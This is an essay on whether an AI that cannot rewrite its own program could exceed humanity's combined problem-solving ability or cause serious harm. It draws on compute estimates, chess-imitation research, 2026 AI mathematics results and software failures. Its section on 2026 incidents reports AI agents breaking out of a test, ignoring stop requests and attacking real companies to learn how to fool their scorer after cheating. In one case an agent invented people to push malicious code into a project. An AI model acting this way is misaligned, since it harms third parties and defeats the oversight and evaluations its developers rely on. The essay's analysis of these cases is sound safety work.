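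This is a good reason to expect a superhuman AI to disappoint people who hope for instant cures, but a weaker reason to expect humanity to stay ahead, because human researchers have to wait just as long for the results of a drug trial. Humanity's advantage is that it already owns the laboratories, which is again a matter of access. Kelly accepts that simulations can help identify the most promising experiments, so a better thinker with the same laboratories might need fewer trials.

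Kelly also objects that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because intelligence has no single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. He compares this with physical work, where machines as a class outdo people at lifting, cutting and moving fast, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

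An AI that solved every problem humanity can solve, plus others, would exceed humanity on any scale. The comparison is harder when each side is better at something. Suppose that in one year an AI proves 900 theorems and cures one disease, while people working without it prove 300 theorems and cure four diseases. The AI wins by 901 to 304 if every problem counts equally, but humanity wins by 4,300 to 1,900 if a cure counts as much as a thousand theorems. Sukin's total requires choosing such weights, and people could reasonably disagree about them.

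The lack of a single scale doesn't prevent every comparison, though. Chollet had claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence, partly because no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with rules for predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the results so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

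(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half before any flips and five sixths after four heads in a row. It catches up with the fixed rule after a couple of hundred flips of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, and does far better than the fixed rule on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can also notice when heads and tails alternate, which neither rule can do. In a world with patterns like these, it makes sense to call one predictor more general than another.

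This is a fair answer to the claim that all intelligence is equally specialised. It is less useful for comparing an AI with humanity, since each may have strengths the other lacks.

### Whether AI tools count as humanity's

Chollet also wrote that "We are our tools". Taken literally, this makes every AI that people use part of humanity, and no AI could exceed a total that already includes it. Leaving out only the AI under test also produces odd results. If two companies built equally good AIs, both far better at solving problems than people without AI, neither AI would exceed humanity, because humanity would still have the other one. If one company then deleted its model, the remaining AI would qualify as a superintelligence without having improved.

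The better solution is to limit humanity to the tools it had on a chosen date. For Sukin's claim, the natural choice is April 2015, when he made it. People would keep their laboratories, search engines, ordinary software and the chess programs of the time, but not the large language models that came later. The AI would get the same written records and instruments, and people to carry out its experiments, but no human help with the thinking. Another possibility is to give people last year's AI and test the new one against both together. That would instead measure how much the new AI adds, and the people and their AI would become harder to beat with every release.

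In March 2024, Elon Musk posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. His Davos forecasts of January 2026 put both dates one or two years later. He didn't specify how he would measure the combined intelligence of all humans, or whether they could use AI themselves. The first forecast can be checked by comparing AI with individual experts, but without a way to measure combined intelligence, it is hard to tell what would prove the second one wrong.

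### Counting operations

Raw computing power at least offers a single scale. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain can do. One of his methods estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, and suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second is enough. Another uses the brain's energy supply and a physical limit on the efficiency of computing to set an upper bound. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

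At 10¹⁵ each, 8 billion brains amount to 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second. For the machines, the research organisation Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in units of one Nvidia H100, a popular chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That puts the total at about 20 million at the end of 2025. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* converts each into about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which makes 2 × 10²² altogether. (Epoch's unit is based on simpler 8-bit operations, and counting those would roughly double the figure.)

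On the central estimate, then, one H100 matches one brain, and humanity has 400 times as much computing power as its AI chips. The gap is closing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly six times. If the stock grew 2.5 times a year from the end of 2025, it would overtake humanity at these dates:

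| Operations per second for one brain | Total for 8 billion brains | Multiple of the 2025 chips | Year of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | 4 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 2037 |

A ten-thousandfold uncertainty about the brain moves the date by only ten years, because the assumed growth is so fast. But that growth may not last. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws about twice as much power in total as its chips do. Running one H100 for every person would take roughly three times the electricity the world now generates, so the middle date depends on chips becoming much more efficient.

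No single AI has access to the total, either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is about 9% of the world's stock. OpenAI used roughly half its computing in 2025 to serve customers.

The stronger objection is that counting operations doesn't measure problem-solving power. The world has about 9 million full-time researchers by UNESCO's count. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the AI chips of 2025 already had more than twice the computing power of all their brains combined, yet AI plainly didn't do twice as much research as they did. By the same estimate, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had the computing power of 400 brains in 2020, but nobody had software that could make it think like even one.

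Carlsmith's estimates assume that the right software exists, though he notes that it may be very hard to create. They also assume enough memory and connections fast enough to keep the processors busy. Memory and connection speed can matter more than the number of operations. Epoch AI found that in one year the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

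A good method can outweigh an enormous difference in computing power. There are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips through 30 towns. Finding the shortest by checking them one by one, at 30 operations each, would take all the AI chips of 2025 about 200 years. A laptop with a good algorithm can find it, and prove that it is the shortest, in about a second.

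## Whether systems with fixed programs could exceed humanity as a whole

An AI needs good methods as well as computing power, and Sukin's third premise implies that no method people can write will take it beyond humanity's total ability. An AI could surpass a single human expert without any change to its program by thinking faster, running many copies of itself, learning from the records of many people, or practising on problems where it can check its own answers. Humanity as a whole is much harder to surpass, because it already has billions of minds, wrote those records, and can check answers too.

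### Thinking faster

Sukin's comparison only makes sense over a given period, so speed matters even though it doesn't let a mind reach any answer that it couldn't have reached with more time. A crowd saves time only on work that its members can do in parallel. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, each of which takes a specialist a week and depends on the one before. One specialist would need almost two years, and a million would need about as long because they couldn't work on different steps at the same time. A machine that was no cleverer than a specialist but thought a thousand times as fast would need about 17 hours.

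Few real problems are that sequential, since people can guess at later steps or try several approaches at once. Much work also involves waiting. If developing a drug takes four years of thinking and six years of trials, the same machine would still need a little over six years. Speed alone could therefore let a machine outperform organised humanity on some problems in mathematics or programming, but it would help much less in medicine.

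A recent case from mathematics suggests how large the advantage could be. The Navier–Stokes problem, nearly 90 years old, concerns whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that an unreleased model had developed a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 hours putting it into a form a computer could check. Those hours may leave out some human work, however. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

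### Running many copies

Human expertise is slow to produce and impossible to duplicate. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern points out that a world-champion Go player emerges from millions of children after at least 15 years of training, while anyone with AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. A company with one expert-level model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

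AI systems could become numerous enough to compare with humanity. If each of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100s could do the work of one researcher, day and night, together they would work roughly as many hours as the world's 9 million researchers. No existing software gets that much work out of a chip, so the comparison only indicates scale.

Copies of an AI may also work together better than people do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that slow speech and writing limit what people can do collectively, as does the difficulty of coordinating individuals who are all different. Millions of copies of one AI could exchange information much faster.

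But copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million copies' guesses is about as accurate as the average of two independent guesses. People differ in training, interests and temperament, which makes them harder to coordinate but less likely to all miss the same thing. Copies are more useful for searching, where only one has to succeed and operators can tell each to try something different. Even so, none of them will find an approach that the model would never generate.

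### Learning from weak chess players

Large language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote, so one might expect them to be no better than those people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They used about a billion games people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, and trained separate models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, counting a draw as half a win.

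The models were transformers with 50 million weights, and they learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. The researchers didn't give them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, levels they had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. If the model couldn't produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

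A language model gives each possible next character a probability and then picks one at random. At a temperature setting of 1, it follows those probabilities exactly, and at lower temperatures it increasingly favours the most probable character. At 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, though Zhang and colleagues also give a figure of about 1450 for the first. The first model should therefore have scored well over 90% against the best players it had learned from. But the model that had learned from players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players.

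A simplified example shows why a low temperature helps. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move, 30% make one blunder and 30% make another. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays the good move 40% of the time, just like the players. The temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, after which the model rescales them to add up to 100%:

| Temperature | Good move | Each blunder |
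|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.001 | Practically 100% | Practically 0% |

In effect, the model plays the move its teachers choose most often. As in Condorcet's jury theorem, this works when the teachers' mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't outperform its best teacher, because its expected result is the average of its teachers' results. At a low enough temperature it can, if the most popular choices are better on the whole than the best teacher's. This can happen, for example, when a single teacher knows the right move but sometimes plays at random, or when several teachers each understand different kinds of position and play at random in the rest.

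Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers analysed 100 games by the model that had learned from the weakest players, and used Stockfish to estimate its chances of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised these chances by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time instead of 23%. One would expect this pattern if weak players often play reasonably and then make a serious mistake at a critical moment.

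The third model probably failed to improve because stronger players agree more, including about bad moves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. They found less variety in the stronger groups' moves, but they compared only three groups and could measure variety only in common positions, which exclude most of the middle of the game.

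The study shows that a model trained to imitate chess players can beat each of them, but not that it can beat all of them together. The players could have voted on moves, as the World team did against Kasparov, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a model against such a vote. The model does have one advantage over counting past moves, because nearly every position after about move 15 is new and it can infer from similar positions what the players would probably favour. That makes the crowd's judgement quick and easy to obtain, but not necessarily better. Humanity also includes many players rated far above 1500, whom the researchers deliberately left out. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

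### Learning from everything people have written

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI trained only to imitate people could still exceed human abilities. They point out that developers train language models on nearly all available text, so a model can plan with broader knowledge than any individual has. It can also use software tools, write new ones, and search through possibilities much faster than people can, as the Go program AlphaGo did. It can also run as many copies, and they think this alone may be enough to take an imitator beyond human capabilities.

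Most of these advantages are over one person, and several don't come from imitation. For example, a model that writes a search program and runs it on a thousand computers has done more than imitate. The argument shows that a system can start with imitation and go beyond it without changing its program, but doesn't measure how far.

Breadth of knowledge seems to be less of an advantage over humanity as a whole, which wrote all the text the system learned from. But people may have written down facts that no one is in a position to use. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described fish oil as making blood less viscous, while others described unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers go numb in the cold. The two groups of papers hardly mentioned each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial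 later found that it helped some patients. A system that had read everything might find many such connections, and so solve problems that organised humanity had the information to solve but hadn't.

Reading widely can also produce results that only look new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions that people had already published. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 was still useful, since it found papers he had missed.

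A milder version of the same difficulty affected stronger results in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that an early version of the company's model Astra had solved, or made substantial progress on, long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The poor citation doesn't make the results wrong, but it means people had done more of the work than it seemed.

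### Practising against a checkable goal

An AI that practises can surpass everything in human records, because it can correct its mistakes by checking its results against its goal. AlphaZero learned this way. Programs are now far better than people at chess and Go, and Gwern notes that by 2018 adding a human partner no longer improved a program's play. This is better evidence about humanity as a whole than any match against a champion. If strong players can't improve the program's play, a committee of them would be very unlikely to beat it, however long they prepared.

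Such goals are hard to find outside games. Mathematics is promising because proof assistants such as Lean can check each step of a proof written in their programming language. An AI can attempt a proof, find out whether Lean accepts it, and try again or train on the result. But Lean can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, and somebody has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

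Writing proofs for Lean can also take a huge amount of work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the ordinary proof could cite.

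### Epoch AI's 68 open problems

FrontierMath Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test made up of 68 problems that nobody had solved when the test began. Bloom chose them from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026. Many Erdős problems have attracted little attention and turn out to be fairly easy, so he picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

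Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests whether an AI can prove or disprove mathematical statements in Lean. The AI gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It can also keep notes, write programs and delegate tasks to other agents. It doesn't change its weights or the scaffold, so this is a fair test of what a fixed program can do by changing its data.

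GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the first run, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different arrangements of the agent. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
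| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

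The repeated attempts are also some evidence about the value of running many copies. Three problems were solved on some attempts but not on others, so repetition helped with those. But Epoch AI tried most of the remaining problems two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and every attempt failed. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of no successes would be only about 3%, so the average chance of success was probably lower than 2%. Running a thousand copies might still solve a few more of these problems, but it would be expensive.

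Nobody who had tried these problems had solved them, so each solution goes beyond what humanity had achieved on that problem. However, humanity's score on this test was zero by design, so an AI could not do worse. A fair comparison would also include problems that people had solved and AI couldn't, in proportion to how common they are. The test also compares Astra with the effort people actually made, which for most of these problems was a few specialists working now and then. It provides little evidence of what a thousand mathematicians could do if they spent a year on one problem.

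### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers.

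The average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, while the Navier–Stokes work used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. If that is right, most of the manuscripts depended little on large numbers of copies working together, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

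The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the work to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

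Importance is harder to check than correctness. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In the Information Age essay, a mathematician writes that a colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't understand the paper. A proof that nobody can follow gives other mathematicians little to build on, even if it settles the question.

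Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that OpenAI's model had thought of some of the problems itself. These problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, it would weaken the idea that machines can only answer questions that people put to them.

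The Erdős problems provide a partial outside check on the release. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's set. Epoch AI credits the October release with many of these solutions and links to its Lean proofs. Two months earlier, Astra had solved five, using more than $220,000 of computing.

### One mathematician or all of them

Mathematicians usually describe AI's level by comparing it with individuals. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, told Sky News that during 2026 AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician, and then a top researcher. He said this before the October release, though Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reported it afterward. An AI at that level would not yet meet Bostrom's standard in mathematics, because it would equal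 the best people without greatly exceeding them. It would be even further from Sukin's standard, since a top researcher is one person among tens of thousands.

The October manuscripts suggest a stronger comparison, with everything mathematicians had achieved on those problems. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, a commentary on the release, relays a count that the release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Ranking problems by importance is subjective, and the count depends on proofs that experts have not finished checking. The commentary also quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who had proved the result on the Riemann hypothesis would immediately receive a Fields Medal, of which at most four are awarded every four years.

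If most of the important claims turn out to be correct, one company's AI would have settled more famous problems in a few months than all the world's mathematicians normally do in several years. That would put it ahead of organised humanity at proving or disproving statements that people already consider important, and it would be the first time an AI had such a lead outside games. This is only part of mathematicians' work, which also includes developing theories and explaining to one another why a result is true. The AI also built on centuries of their work, but human mathematicians do the same, so that doesn't disqualify it.

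AI companies use AI to write some of their own software, so these systems don't perfectly match Sukin's description of an AI whose program people wrote. But the model couldn't rewrite the software that ran it when it needed a better idea. Its ability came from its weights, its prompt and the text it produced as it worked.

Sukin's total also covers medicine, engineering, politics and every other field, and the mathematical results provide little evidence about those. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it doesn't require waiting for experiments, most of the relevant knowledge is in print, and a computer can check the answers. A fixed program could in principle be ahead of humanity in every field with these features and far behind in the rest. Whether it exceeded humanity in total would depend on how much weight each field gets.

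### Diminishing returns and hard problems

Some sceptics argue that intelligence has diminishing returns, so even a much better thinker wouldn't solve many more problems. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied this argument to AIs that design other AIs. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, noted that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, and concluded that people who work on such problems need never fear running out of work.

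Gwern replies that an AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam's later version of the argument is that the same amount of computing produces a smaller improvement each time. Gwern accepts that this may be true, but points out that an AI could use more computing and that improvement only has to continue past the human level. Naam's argument also concerns a chain of AIs designing better AIs, which a machine with a fixed program doesn't need.

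Myhrvold's argument has a different weakness, because chess and Go are extremely hard in the technical sense, yet programs have surpassed people at both. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest round trip through many cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet Gwern notes that people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and have found a route through 1.9 million cities around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Any limits that remain also apply to human brains.

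Diminishing returns may even make humanity easier to overtake. Suppose each extra item in a problem doubles the work. A machine with a thousand times humanity's computing power could then handle only ten more items than humanity can, which seems to support the sceptics. But the same arithmetic limits humanity, since 8 billion people who shared the work perfectly could handle only 33 more items than one person. An AI with a method that could handle 40 more items than a person would therefore outperform everyone combined.

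Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, compared with a peak of 2882 for the world champion, Magnus Carlsen. That gap gives the program an expected score of about 94% in a single game, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a good reason not to dismiss small advantages in contests such as wars or business competition. Small advantages matter less by Sukin's standard, which concerns how many problems each side can solve, because a program that wins nearly every match may understand only slightly more about chess than its opponent.

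Epoch AI's attempts with Astra show something like diminishing returns. The first run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions. Roughly $200,000 more produced only three new ones, although some of that money paid for repeat attempts at problems Astra had already solved. Progress on the other 63 problems would have been slow if it had depended on spending more on the same model. But within two months, OpenAI published solutions to many of them from another model, whose average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

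## How such a system could cause serious harm without exceeding humanity

Sukin's second claim is that an AI unable to rewrite its program could still cause a lot of problems. This claim doesn't depend on how the mathematical results of 2026 turn out. To do harm, an AI only has to get past the people and safeguards in its way at the time, and sometimes there are none. It doesn't have to exceed humanity, which would mean solving more problems than everyone combined.

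### Why harm takes less ability

Damage is often easier than defence. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers that outsiders can reach, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attacker. The chance that all of them hold is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one. The attacker may succeed while knowing much less than the company's engineers, because one weak computer is enough. But defenders can improve their odds by adding layers. If the attacker has to get through three layers like this one, the chance of success falls to about 25%.

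Machines also act faster than people can respond, as Wiener warned in 1960. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a 376-byte program, infected most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. It only copied itself, and most people who might have stopped it learned of it after it had finished spreading.

A fault in one copy of a program is usually a fault in every copy. Suppose each of a thousand hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its records system on any given day. If they all use different software, about ten lose their records on a typical day and can send patients to the others. If they all use the same software and it fails everywhere at once, no hospital loses its records on 99 days out of 100, and all thousand lose them on the remaining day. Both arrangements average ten failures a day, but the second is far more dangerous because when the software fails,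 no working hospital is left to take the patients.

Humanity also can't use its whole ability at short notice. Sukin's total is what people can solve in a given time, and in the first hour of an emergency that may be very little. The best specialists may be asleep, work for another company, or not know that anything is wrong. An AI that can do its damage in an hour therefore only has to outperform the people on duty.

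### Two software failures

Programs with no general intelligence have already done great damage in these ways. In 2012 one of them nearly destroyed Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, it happened as follows:

1. Knight stopped using a trading routine called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter that told the routine when it had filled an order, and they didn't test the routine again.
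2. In July 2012 Knight began to install new code on eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old routine. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked.
3. On the morning of 1 August, customers' orders reached that server and switched on the old routine. Without its counter, the routine kept on trading long after it had filled the orders.

In 45 minutes the program turned 212 orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) says the loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight's systems had sent its staff 97 automatic emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, engineers made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where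 it was working. Traders on the other side gained much of what Knight lost, so the world as a whole lost less than Knight did.

CrowdStrike, a security company, caused widespread damage on 19 July 2024 with a faulty update to Falcon, its software for protecting computers from attack. The company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A program that should have caught the fault had a bug and approved the file. Windows computers that loaded the file tried to read memory outside the permitted area and crashed.

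Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was enough to disrupt hospitals and airlines around the world. Recovery took much longer than the mistake. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of Windows computers running Falcon was back to about 99% of its earlier level by 29 July, ten days later. Rough estimates of the total cost commonly exceed $10 billion.

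The faulty file held configuration data, and CrowdStrike points out that it was "not code". In Sukin's terms, the program on those computers stayed the same and only its data changed. CrowdStrike's engineers made the change, so the program didn't modify itself, but the incident shows how much harm a fixed program can do when it reads the wrong data.

Neither program did anything to keep itself running. Once people understood the fault, they could disconnect the server or delete the file. AI agents may be harder to stop because they can look for another way when something blocks them.

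### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses when many of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

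According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already obtained answers by cheating, and in their messages they assumed that the scorer would detect this and reject the answers. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Hundreds of agents broke into a real company because they misunderstood their own test, a mistake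 that a more capable system might not have made.

The attack also gives some support to the idea that many copies can achieve more than one. METR found that the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. But they were far from a single superior mind, as OpenAI describes agents that got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. Their messages contained what they learned from one another, so in Sukin's terms they became more effective by changing data.

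OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

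Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The most serious incident involved four of these runs, in which a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. By the time of publication, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

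Because of a setup error, the models had internet access even though Anthropic had told them they didn't, and they mostly treated the real companies as part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic says that basic methods were enough in every case, so breaking into a real company didn't take exceptional ability. The incidents were rare, at about one run in 23,500, but a developer that carries out hundreds of thousands of such runs can still expect several.

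The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it, although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

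A person who maintained the project refused the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm from it. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters, so the rate of ten runs in 122 doesn't show how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. Still, AISI considers that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on human vigilance. The person who refused the code didn't need to be better at solving problems than Mythos 5, so preventing harm can take less ability than the attacker has.

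### Biological misuse

An AI confined to a computer could still cause physical harm by helping someone who wants to cause it. The greatest worry is that language models might enable people with little training to make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this in a real laboratory.

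The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had much laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

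Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one language model.

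The trial can't rule out a benefit, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also gave participants an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so success in the trial would not mean that someone could carry out a whole project alone.

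The trial's main limitation is the models it used. It ran from June to August 2025, and GPT-5 was available for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and it is even less informative about the models of late 2026. The participants were also novices, so the result doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain.

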